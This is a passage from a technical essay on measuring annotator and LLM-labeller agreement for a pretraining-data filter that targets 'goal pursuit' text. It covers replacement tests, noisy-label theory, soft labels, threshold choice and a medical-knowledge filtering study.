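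Kappas like those in *Essential-Web v1.0* can't show whether a model is more accurate or just more consistently biased. To find out, a project needs labels made without the same biases, such as those of experts who check every question in the rubric and cite the words that support each answer. It can also write test pages whose correct label follows from the rubric, such as two versions of a recipe, one with a baker who carries it out and one without.

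### Testing whether a model can replace a person

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test for whether a project can use a model instead of recruiting another annotator. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 documents:

1. Leave out one person. For each document, count how many of the remaining people agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out.
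2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the model is.
4. Repeat for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

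Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt.

The basic version of the test is risky for a rare label. Suppose the three people have the error rates above, prevalence is 5% and the model answers "no" to everything. The model does better than any one person on about 4.4 documents in 100, mostly because it avoids that person's false alarms, does worse on about 2.6 and ties on the rest. With an allowance of 0.1, it would almost always pass on 100 random documents despite finding no demonstrations. Calderon and colleagues offer a modification for unbalanced labels, and a goal-pursuit project should use it or test on an enriched sample.

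*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents the team's later test, in which the researcher repeatedly resamples the documents, draws three human labels for each and replaces one of the three with the model's. The researcher then calculates Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement. By default, the model passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by no more than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. The same people don't have to label every document, so the test suits projects that divide the work among many annotators.

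Alpha corrects for chance, so this version catches the model that always answers "no". The expected values for the three imaginary models are:

| Model | Alpha for three people | Alpha for two people and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Always answers "no" | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Flags all demonstrations and all recipes | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The model that flags recipes would easily pass Omar and colleagues' test. They state that the test uses no ground truth and measures whether a model preserves the signal that annotators share. A bias that annotators share is part of that signal. They also advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

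They ran it on 20 datasets with 18 models. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. Often, about 100 documents were enough. The result depended mainly on the dataset, so a pass on hate speech or app reviews does little to predict the result for goal pursuit.

### Over-labelling of plans

The closest evidence on goals comes from *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents' personalities. In it, the language model GPT-OSS-120B labelled 947,383 steps from agents' logs using the taxonomy of agent behaviour described earlier. For each step, the model picked out up to three short quotes and gave each one a category. One person then labelled 56 steps from eight logs for comparison.

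| Category | Steps marked by the person | By the model | By both | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executing | 41 | 34 | 28 | 0.25 |
| Planning | 11 | 22 | 7 | 0.22 |
| Reasoning | 8 | 18 | 4 | 0.14 |
| Memory | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The numbers for "both" follow from the other columns. Across all ten categories, kappa was 0.30.

The model found planning in twice as many steps as the person did. If the person was right, only 7 of its 22 planning labels were correct. It probably reacted to phrases that sound like plans, such as "next, I'll check the file". Models similarly relied on single words with the Mandarin picture stories.

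But the human annotator may have missed some of the planning, and without a second one, we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the model's errors. The sample is also small, at 56 steps. Two people using the same taxonomy agreed much better in Gao and colleagues' study, but someone had already selected the quotes they labelled, so they couldn't disagree about which quotes to choose.

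If a language model labels plans as goal pursuit too often, the errors would matter most for wishes and intentions. A filter trained on those labels would remove people's New Year's resolutions, for example. The designers can test for over-labelling by writing pairs of passages that differ only in whether anyone acts. Under the recommended combination, "I'm planning to repaint the kitchen" should get a no, and "I moved the fridge out so that I could repaint the kitchen" should get a yes.

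### Errors that models share

Some projects have several models label each document and take a majority vote. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each mislabel 10% of documents on a yes/no question. If their mistakes are independent, any two of them agree on 82% of documents, and the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If instead all three mislabel the same 8% of documents, and only their remaining mistakes are independent, any two agree on 96%, but the majority is wrong on about 8%, nearly three times as many as before.

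The kappa of 0.81 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 could mean that both models label accurately or that they make the same errors. Gao and colleagues' study is more worrying, because three models agreed far more with each other than with people about detailed categories of agent behaviour. Models may share errors because their developers train them on much of the same web text.

Choosing a teacher model by its agreement with other models rewards it for repeating those models' mistakes. A small sample labelled by people would correct for this, provided they labelled it before seeing any model's answers. A majority vote between models can still remove occasional slips, but a unanimous vote doesn't prove that a label is right.

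### Sensitivity to wording

Fereidouni and colleagues used eight prompts, which differed in whether they included examples, explicit rules and a list of the permissions the app requests. The smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, had F1 scores from 0.54 to 0.82 depending on the prompt, and adding the permissions lowered its score most. Llama-3.3-70B stayed between 0.95 and 0.97, so using a larger model seems to partly solve the problem of sensitivity to the prompt.

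Adding explicit rules to the simplest prompt raised the score for four of the ten models and lowered it for six. Most of these changes amount to a few reviews out of 300 and could be chance. Even so, the designers can't assume that a rule that helped people will also help a model. They should test each change to the rubric on both people and models.

Prompts with similar scores can also produce different labels. Two prompts for Llama-3.3-70B tied at 0.97, and the team chose the longer one because they expected it to work better on the full collection. If each prompt led to about nine mistakes, the two sets of labels could differ on as many as 18 of the 300 reviews. The team could have run both prompts on a few thousand more reviews, then read and labelled by hand only those where the answers differed. Those reviews would help show what the prompt leaves unclear.

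### False confidence on borderline documents

A model that must answer yes or no gives the same kind of answer to an obvious document as to a borderline one. A project needs several human labels for each borderline document to find out how the model handles it.

Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this kind in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* Its seven datasets of 1,500 items include medical questions, social media posts and product images. Five professional annotators labelled each item under detailed guidelines, which the team had revised after a pilot. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.84 on the six datasets where it applies.

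The team counted a model's answer as correct if at least two of the five people gave it. With a simple prompt, models were correct on 60% of items on average. A system of several models that learned rules from its own errors reached 75%, while people reached 89%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. A person's answer counted as correct if at least one of the other four people gave it, so a model that behaved exactly like a sixth annotator would score lower than the people.

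The kappas, by contrast, understate how much the model disagreed with people. Ke and colleagues calculated them for a group of six, made up of the five people and the model. Of the 15 pairs, 10 consist of two people, so most of the figure reflects agreement between people. On one image dataset, kappa was 0.59 for the people alone and 0.42 with the model added. For the five pairs that include the model to lower kappa that much, their average must have been only about 0.1. Projects should report agreement between the model and each person separately.

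Every method became less accurate as the human annotators agreed less, which is a reason for caution about borderline documents. For a yes/no label, however, the scoring rule would hide this problem. If three people answer yes and two answer no, either answer from the model counts as correct. The model could label every such document "yes" without losing a point, and a filter built on its labels would delete them all.

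A better check is to ask the model for the probability of a yes and compare it with the share of people who answered yes. If people split evenly on a group of documents and the model gives nearly all of them a 95% probability of yes, it is treating one defensible reading as the only one. Running the prompt again won't reveal this, because a model can give the same overconfident answer every time. Omar and colleagues also cite several studies in which models disagreed with experts while sounding fluent or confident.

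### Conclusions drawn from model labels

Systematic errors in model labels can produce false findings. Suppose 5% of forum posts and 5% of news articles contain goal pursuit. A model that too readily labels plans as goal pursuit flags 9% of the forum posts, where people often write about their intentions, and 6% of the news articles. With 100,000 documents of each kind, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.2 percentage points. The three-point gap would look like a real difference, and labelling more documents would shrink the margin of error without removing the gap.

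The study of agents' personalities may have this problem. Zhao and colleagues conclude that newer models are more "planful". Of the 31 behavioural features that passed their tests, 20 involve planning or reasoning, the categories that their annotating model marked about twice as often as the person did. When the team split each model's logs for a task in half, the share of planning labels had a reliability of 0.96. But an annotating model that consistently mislabels certain phrases as planning would give equally stable results, so newer agents may just be writing more sentences that sound like plans.

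Calderon and colleagues list several statistical methods for correcting estimates built on model labels. The basic idea is to measure the model's average error on a random sample that people have labelled, and then subtract it:

corrected share = share flagged by the model in the whole collection − (share flagged by the model in the sample − share flagged by people in the sample)

Suppose the model flags 6% of a million documents. People carefully label 1,000 of these million documents, chosen at random, and find that the model wrongly flagged 15 and missed 5. It therefore flagged 10 too many out of 1,000, or one percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 5%. The margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for an estimate from the 1,000 human labels alone. Without the model, people would have to label about 2,400 documents to get the same margin of error.

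The gain depends on the model's accuracy. If the model had flagged 9% of the collection, and the human sample had shown 50 documents wrongly flagged and 10 missed, the corrected estimate would still be 5%, but with a margin of error of 1.5 points. The human labels alone would have given a slightly smaller margin. To compare forums with news, the project would also need a human-labelled sample from each, because the model's average error differs between them.

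The correction removes the model's bias but not that of the human annotators. It also applies only to totals and averages. It can show that the model flags too many documents, but not which ones, so the classifier's training labels stay the same.

### A validation protocol

No published protocol covers goal pursuit, but these steps address the problems above:

1. Divide the human-labelled documents into examples for the prompt, a development set and a test set. Use the development set to choose the model and the wording, and open the test set only once.
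2. Have at least three people label each test document without seeing any model's answers. Use an enriched sample with known weights, so that it contains enough demonstrations.
3. Record the exact model version and prompt. Label the test documents with several rewordings of the prompt and report how many labels change.
4. Report the model's kappa and positive agreement with each person, next to the same figures for each pair of people. Do this for every question in the rubric.
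5. Run a replacement test that corrects for chance, and don't treat a pass as evidence that the labels are valid.
6. Have experts check a random selection of documents on which the model and the people agree, as well as those on which they disagree. Shared biases appear only in the first group.
7. Test the model on pairs of written passages, such as a wish and an action, or a recipe with and without a baker.
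8. Sort the test documents into clear and borderline ones, and report the results for each group.

The last step needs care because annotators also disagree when one of them makes a mistake. In the worked example with 5% prevalence, at least two of three annotators flag about 52 documents in 1,000, and the third disagrees on half of them. All of these disagreements come from errors, since every document in the example has a correct label. The earlier procedure for sorting disagreements applies here too, and only documents that neither rereading nor a new rule could settle should count as borderline. The sorting should not use the model's answers.

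An invented example shows why the results need separate rows:

| Kind of document | Documents | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear demonstrations | 100 | 96 |
| Clearly not demonstrations | 800 | 8 |
| Borderline | 100 | 85 |

The model makes only 12 mistakes on the 900 clear documents, but 85 of its 189 flags (45%) are on documents that careful people could label either way. To delete less text, the developer could revise the prompt until the model labels most of those 85 "can't tell", and set the filter to keep any document with that label.

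## What low agreement does to a trained classifier

When annotators disagree, some of their labels are wrong. Wrong training labels can make a classifier worse, and wrong test labels distort its score. The score can therefore be poor even when the classifier is good, or excellent because the classifier has learned annotators' mistakes that also appear in the test labels.

### How test labels limit the score

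In the worked example, 50 of 1,000 documents (5%) are true cases. An annotator flags 40 of those 50 (80%) and about 47.5 of the other 950 (5%), so only 40 of the 87.5 positive labels (46%) are right.

Suppose a developer scores a perfect classifier against this annotator. The classifier flags exactly the 50 true cases, and the annotator flagged 40 of those:

precision = 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80

recall = 40 ÷ 87.5 = 0.46

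F1 = 2 × 40 ÷ (50 + 87.5) = 0.58

To score above 0.58 against the annotator's labels, a classifier would have to predict the annotator's mistakes. A developer who didn't know this might reject a perfect classifier because of its score.

Noisy test labels can also favour the wrong classifier. Suppose one classifier flags all 50 true cases and 50 other documents, while another flags 25 true cases and nothing else. Both have a true F1 of 0.67. Scored against the annotator's labels, the first gets 0.45 and the second gets 0.36, because the annotator, like the first classifier, flags too many documents. These scores would mislead a developer who wanted to delete as little as possible into choosing the first classifier.

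Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, propose a way to correct classifier scores for disagreement between annotators. In many crowdsourced datasets, annotators answer some questions twice, which shows how often they contradict themselves. The method uses these repeated answers to estimate the label each annotator would give most often if asked many times, then compares the classifier's prediction with each of those labels instead of with a single combined one. The researchers tested it on a popular dataset for detecting toxic comments, using ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Reported scores are as high as 0.95, but after the correction even a classifier that matched every combined label would reach only 0.73. The correction made little difference on object recognition, where people mostly agree.

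The corrected score estimates how many people would agree with the classifier's decisions. That matters for a website whose users see the decisions, but a pretraining filter's decisions aren't shown to users. For goal pursuit, the method is more useful for separating annotators' slips from their lasting opinions. If every mistake in the worked example were a slip that the annotator wouldn't usually repeat, the correction would ideally raise the perfect classifier's score from 0.58 to 1, but much of the gap would remain if the annotators held firmly to different standards. Gordon and colleagues also point out that a team can estimate the highest possible score before it collects a full dataset, so a pilot could do this for goal pursuit.

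In *Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling*, Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to sort English and Italian YouTube comments and Slovenian tweets into four categories, from acceptable to violent. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.6 between annotators in all three languages, and 0.57 to 0.60 between the classifiers and the annotators on new comments. They conclude that the classifiers can't improve drastically because annotator agreement limits them.

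If many of the disagreements are random, a classifier can agree with each annotator more than the annotators agree with each other. The two annotators in the worked example have a positive agreement of 0.39, but a perfect classifier scores 0.58 against either of them. A classifier that scored 0.39 would match the annotators and still have a lot of room to improve. The Slovenian data suggest that some of the disagreement there was random, since annotators who labelled the same tweets twice agreed with themselves with an alpha of only 0.79.

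The same study shows how an overall score can hide failure on a rare label. The classifiers labelled less than 1% of the comments in each collection as violent. When Kralj Novak and colleagues reduced the task to violent or not, accuracy on new comments was 99% in every language, but alpha was only 0.26 to 0.39. For the violent label, the annotators' F1 with each other was 0.55 to 0.62 and the classifiers' was 0.26 to 0.39. Kralj Novak and colleagues attribute the classifiers' low scores to the shortage of violent examples in the training data. A goal-pursuit classifier could have the same problem if the narrow version of the label is rare.

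### When voting helps

Combining several annotators' labels removes many random mistakes. If three annotators err independently, at least two of them flag a true case with this probability:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

At least two wrongly flag any other document with this probability:

0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.00725

In 1,000 documents, the majority therefore flags 50 × 0.896 = 44.8 true cases and 950 × 0.00725 = 6.9 false ones. Its positive labels are right 44.8 ÷ 51.7 = 87% of the time, compared with 46% for one annotator. A perfect classifier would get an F1 of 0.88 when scored against the majority labels. With five annotators, 98% of the positive labels would be right.

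Now suppose that each annotator still wrongly flags about 48 documents, but all three flag the same recipes. Voting no longer removes these false alarms, even though each annotator is as accurate as before.

| | Independent mistakes | The same 48 recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa between two annotators | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Share of the majority's positive labels that are right | 87% | 48% |
| F1 of a perfect classifier against the majority | 0.88 | 0.63 |
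| F1 of a classifier that also flags the 48 recipes | 0.60 | 0.97 |

The right-hand column would look much better in a published paper, with a kappa of 0.90 and a classifier that scores 0.97, but about half of the documents that classifier flags are recipes. If the developer ran it on a million similar documents, it would wrongly remove about 48,000 of them. Both figures are higher because the annotators make the same mistakes, so the developer couldn't detect the problem from either one.

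Jiang and colleagues' classifier for agent-like text has the same weakness, because a language model labelled both its training data and its test data.

### Why training removes some errors and keeps others

Training has an effect similar to voting, except that the votes come from different documents. Suppose the training data include thousands of accounts of burglaries, and annotators label each one "yes" 80% of the time. A classifier that learns to recognise these accounts will also learn that "yes" is by far their most common label, so it will flag all of them, including those the annotators missed. It can therefore be more accurate than the annotators. But if annotators wrongly label 80% of recipes "yes", the classifier will flag all the recipes for the same reason. More data makes the classifier more confident in both cases.

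In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) tested this on simulated data, so that they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 items with five possible labels, added mistakes to the labels to imitate a human annotator, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items. They then tested it on the other 1,000 against both the simulated annotator's labels and the true ones.

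When the annotator's mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the annotator's. It ignored many of the mistakes in training, but those in the test set still lowered its score against the annotator's labels. When the annotator instead overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too. At low kappas, its score against the annotator's labels was then higher than its true accuracy.

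The kappa below which classifier scores became inflated depended on how strongly the items' features predicted the label. When the relationship was very strong, this threshold was about 0.55. When it was moderate or strong, scores were inflated at kappa values that researchers usually tolerate, and when it was weak, they could be inflated even above 0.8. Goal pursuit has no distinctive vocabulary, so the words on a page probably predict it less well than they predict a topic. A classifier's score for goal pursuit could therefore be inflated even with a kappa of 0.8.

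Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in disagreement by taking only the items on which two annotators disagreed and testing whether one annotator's labels are related to the other's. This doesn't work for a yes/no label, because whenever one annotator answered yes, the other must have answered no. A project labelling goal pursuit could instead train a small classifier to predict, from the text of each disputed passage, which annotator flagged it. If the classifier does better than chance on passages left out of its training, the disagreement has a pattern. This check can't find mistakes that the annotators share, since they don't disagree about those.

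Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that a classifier can learn through random mistakes, and work out how to correct for them. They assume that each true case has the same chance of losing its label, and each other document has the same chance of wrongly gaining one. If p is the probability that a document is a true case, the probability that it carries a positive label is:

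p × (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate) + false alarm rate

With the worked example's error rates, a document with probability p of being a true case has a 0.75p + 0.05 chance of a positive label. This chance rises with p, so the mistakes don't change how a good classifier ranks documents, but they do lower the right threshold. A document with an even chance of being a true case gets 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.425, so the developer should flag documents above 0.425 instead of 0.5. At 0.5, the filter would fail to flag documents with up to a 60% chance of being true cases.

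Random mistakes still increase the amount of data needed. Natarajan and colleagues prove a bound under which the worked example would need roughly 2.4 times as much data as it would with correct labels. Flipping 40% of labels in both directions would raise this to about 25 times. Their experiments are consistent with this. On a large artificial dataset, a classifier's accuracy fell only from 90.8% with clean labels to 88.5% with 40% of them flipped. On a heart disease dataset with only 270 records, one of their methods reached 83% accuracy with 20% of labels flipped but 57% with 40% flipped, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 56%.

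Their proofs don't cover mistakes that depend on the document, which they leave to future work. Mistakes in labelling goal pursuit probably do depend on the document, since annotators are much more likely to mislabel a recipe than a train timetable.

### Training on the disagreement itself

A majority vote treats a passage that three annotators flagged in the same way as one that only two flagged. Soft labels keep the difference by recording the share of annotators who answered yes. If that share is q and the classifier's output is p, the usual training penalty is:

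penalty = −q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest when p equals q. If two of three annotators flag most chess commentaries, the classifier learns to give such commentaries a score of about 0.67. Repeating each document with every annotator's label, as Kralj Novak and colleagues did with their comments, has the same effect. Training on majority votes would instead push the score towards 1.

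There is some evidence that keeping the labels separate improves classifiers. Kralj Novak and colleagues cite a survey that found soft labels can do better than combined ones under certain conditions, such as large datasets and high-quality annotators. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) report that their method, which doesn't combine the labels before training, did as well as or better than combining them on seven yes/no tasks. Its uncertainty estimates also matched the annotators' disagreement better than traditional estimates did. They suggest using these estimates to decide when a classifier shouldn't make a prediction, which would suit a filter that has to leave some documents undecided.

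A filter trained on soft labels must still either keep or remove each document. Gordon and colleagues observe that a classifier could reproduce the annotators' votes perfectly and still make decisions that many people would reject, because a website must either delete a comment or keep it. Soft labels give the developer better information for deciding what to filter out, but they preserve disagreement caused by gaps in the rubric as well as disagreement caused by real ambiguity.

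They make most sense when annotators apply the same rules with different strictness. The developer could then also choose whose standard to follow. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) do this for toxicity with "jury learning", in which the developer specifies which people or groups determine the classifier's prediction, and in what proportion. A developer who wanted to delete little text could choose a jury of mostly strict annotators for goal pursuit.

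Collecting several labels for each passage means labelling fewer passages. Kralj Novak and colleagues leave open whether more labels per passage or more passages is better, and whether the answer is the same for training and testing. If annotators' mistakes are random, there is a good case for treating the two differently. Training can average over similar passages, so 30,000 labels may be more useful spread over 30,000 passages than over 10,000. Testing compares the classifier's output with each label individually, so the test set needs several annotators per passage or a careful expert check.

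### What bad labels did to a medical filter

The most relevant experiments on label quality and filtering come from Rathi and Radford. They wanted to know how well filtering could remove a dangerous ability, but lacked the resources to train models large enough to have one, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology. Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, medical devices and human physiology, but excludes psychiatry, public health and cosmetic surgery.

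They labelled individual tokens with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. They kept 600 features that responded to medical text. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a token already marked as medical. They then trained a small classifier on 8.2 million of these labelled tokens. For comparison, they trained a document classifier on labels from Claude Sonnet 4.

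The document filter removes whole documents. The token filter leaves the document in place but stops the model from learning to predict the medical tokens. It has two versions: loss masking, which keeps those tokens visible to the model as context, and removal, which hides them behind a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text so badly that a model trained on unfiltered text could match it with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology, but there was no noticeable loss in other sciences or the humanities.

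The document classifier scored a higher F1 than the token classifier on their own test sets (0.94 against 0.89), but it was the weaker filter. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the classifiers were tested against different labels. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. It could therefore label nearly every document correctly and still remove a lot of useful text.

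They then tested three ways in which labels could be worse.

The first test randomly flipped some of the token classifier's decisions before filtering. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping 10% of its decisions would raise this to about 19%. Even small increases in error made filtering much less effective, though the damage levelled off at high error rates.

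This is compatible with the finding that classifiers can learn despite random mistakes in their training labels, because the flips here were in the filter's output. Correct labels on similar text can outweigh a mistaken label while the classifier is being trained, but the filter's mistakes go straight into the new model's training data. If the filter randomly lets through 10% of the medical tokens it would have caught, the model learns from all of them. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the final classifier is inaccurate, whatever the cause, but doesn't measure how much disagreement between annotators would make it inaccurate.

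Next, they lowered the classifier's threshold so that it caught more medical text, though it also removed more of everything else. With enough compute, this made even a poor classifier useful, because it removed nearly all the medical text and a large model could learn other subjects from what remained. But the filters that removed more text also made the models worse at predicting the text they were supposed to learn.

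The last test used weak labels. Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its sentence or document, and token classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. They also trained large token and document classifiers on labels from much smaller, less accurate ones. The large token classifier became better than the small one that labelled its data, but the large document classifier was consistently worse.

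### Why disputed goal labels are a harder test

Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering for misaligned behaviour. They may be right, but both their subject and their test of bad labels were relatively favourable.

A word like "catheter" appears far more often in medical documents than in others, so a token classifier can learn to treat it as medical even from crude labels. Few words are as specific to goal pursuit. If annotators label whole passages and every token inherits the label, there may be no reliable difference between tokens for the classifier to find. A passage classifier would be the natural choice, but it is more like the document classifier, which didn't improve on its weak teacher.

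The random flips affected all kinds of text equally. If a filter deletes 10% of recipes at random, the model can still learn about cooking from the other 90%. But if the filter has learned to classify recipes as goal pursuit, it deletes almost all of them, and training with more compute can't make up for the missing text.

Missing text that should be removed may also do more harm with a goal filter than with a medical one. If a medical filter consistently missed dermatology, a model trained on the filtered text would learn about skin but not about hearts. If a goal filter consistently missed forum answers about broken software, the model might learn from them how to pursue goals in general, and do so on other topics. Nobody has tested this, but goal pursuit seems more likely than medical facts to transfer from one topic to another.

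### Choosing the threshold

With random mistakes, lowering the threshold catches more true cases and gradually adds false alarms. When annotators disagree about whole kinds of text, it has a more abrupt effect. Suppose a classifier has learned how often annotators flag each of these kinds of passage:

| Kind of passage | Passages in 1,000 | Annotators who answer yes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear demonstrations | 50 | 80% |
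| Chess commentaries | 10 | 50% |
| Instructions | 120 | 30% |
| Everything else | 820 | 5% |

At a threshold of 0.6, the filter removes 50 passages. At 0.4, it also removes the chess commentaries. At 0.2, it also removes all the instructions, for a total of 180 passages. A real classifier would separate the kinds of text less cleanly, but a developer setting the threshold would still be choosing which kinds to delete, even though it would look like choosing a level of caution. A rule in the rubric is a better place for that choice, because annotators and readers can see it.

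Lowering the threshold works best when annotators rarely flag anything wrongly but miss many true cases, and do so at random. The formula from Natarajan and colleagues then gives a starting point:

threshold = (1 − miss rate + false alarm rate) ÷ 2

If annotators miss 40% of true cases and wrongly flag 2% of other documents, the classifier's threshold should be 0.31. The developer can estimate the two rates from a sample that experts have checked. This threshold is right if a wrong deletion is as bad as a missed demonstration, so a developer who considers one worse should adjust it further.

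The filter can also have two thresholds, with an undecided band between them. In the example, a band from 0.4 to 0.6 would contain only the chess commentaries. The developer could keep everything in the band, or have a larger model or a person check it, which would be practical for 1% of passages but not for the 12% that are instructions. Loss masking is a compromise for a disputed passage in the middle of a useful page. The passage stays in the new model's input, so the rest of the page remains coherent, but the model doesn't learn to predict it.

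### High agreement can hide the wrong label

Agreement between annotators doesn't measure accuracy, because two people can make the same mistake. Researchers have sometimes treated it as if it did. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) quote the manual for a well-known collection of labelled conversations, which says that kappa, a measure of agreement, is used to "assess labelling accuracy".

Annotators of goal pursuit might agree because they rely on the same surface cue, such as first-person narration. The cue works fairly well, since people who write "I" are often describing something they tried to do. Suppose that 1,000 pages include 50 true cases, 40 of them in the first person, and that another 60 first-person pages, such as film reviews and wishes, contain no goal pursuit. Two annotators who flag every first-person page will agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1. They will catch 80% of true cases,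 and 40% of their positive labels will be right. The annotators in the worked example also catch 80% of true cases, and a slightly higher share of their positive labels is right, but their kappa is 0.33.

Labels from the two annotators with the lower kappa would also train a much better classifier, since training can average out their independent mistakes. A classifier trained on the other pair's labels would learn to detect first-person narration, so it would miss the log of a program booking a flight and the news story about a firm undercutting its rival.

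A classifier can also pick up such a cue from correct labels if the cue is common enough in the training sample. Rathi and Radford tried to reduce this risk by training only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. The designers can test whether a classifier relies on the cue by rewriting passages. Changing "I rolled back the update" to "the technician rolled back the update" shouldn't affect the classifier's answer, and neither should turning a third-person film review into a first-person one. Large changes in the score would show that the classifier does rely on the cue, even if its F1 is high.

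### Testing whether the label matters

A label can pass all these checks and still be no use for filtering. The rubric defines what goal pursuit looks like in text, but the developer wants to remove the text that makes a model pursue goals. Rathi and Radford acknowledge the same gap in their work. Their classifier detects medical knowledge, but some text may improve a model's medical ability without containing any. They could check that filtering by medical knowledge worked because they trained models on the filtered text and tested them.

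Only the same kind of experiment can show whether a goal-pursuit label matters. It needs at least three otherwise identical models, trained on:

- the unfiltered text
- the text without the passages that the classifier flags
- the text without an equal amount of randomly chosen material

The third model is needed because removing any large amount of text can make a model less capable, and a less capable model may appear less goal-directed. If the second and third models behave alike, the label doesn't pick out text that affects behaviour at that scale. A fourth model, trained without an equal amount of first-person narration, would show whether filtering by that surface cue works just as well.

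The developer could also use the experiment to settle disputes that annotators can't, by training one model with the borderline passages and one without them. If the two models behave differently, the disagreement is worth another round of revision.

Small models may be too weak to test the label. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak to give useful results on medical exams, so they judged those models by how well they predicted medical text. The equivalent for goal pursuit would be how well a model predicts stories about people with goals, but predicting those stories isn't the same as pursuing a goal. A null result from small models would therefore be weak evidence against the label.

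### Matching the response to the disagreement

Revising the rubric is usually the best response to try first, because it can remove a systematic error at its source. The other responses are meant for cases where the rules are already as clear as the designers can make them. Some projects will need more than one response, since different kinds of text can produce different patterns of disagreement.

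| Pattern | Action | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators split on particular kinds of text, and a rule could settle them | Revise the rubric and relabel those kinds | Agreement on fresh passages |
| Annotators agree, but experts or rewritten passages reveal a shared mistake | Revise the rubric, adding examples that break the surface cue | Whether answers still change with the cue |
| Annotators follow the same rules but differ steadily in strictness | Use soft labels, and choose whose standard the filter follows | How much text each standard removes |
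| A small group of passages stays borderline after revision | Keep an undecided band | Whether a model trained without those passages behaves differently |
| Mistakes are scattered, and most are missed true cases | Label more passages and lower the threshold | How much wanted text the filter now removes, and which kinds |
| Annotators barely agree on positive cases after several revisions, or removing the flagged text has no more effect than removing random text from a sufficiently large model's training data | Drop the label, or replace it with a narrower one | Whether the narrower label passes the same tests |
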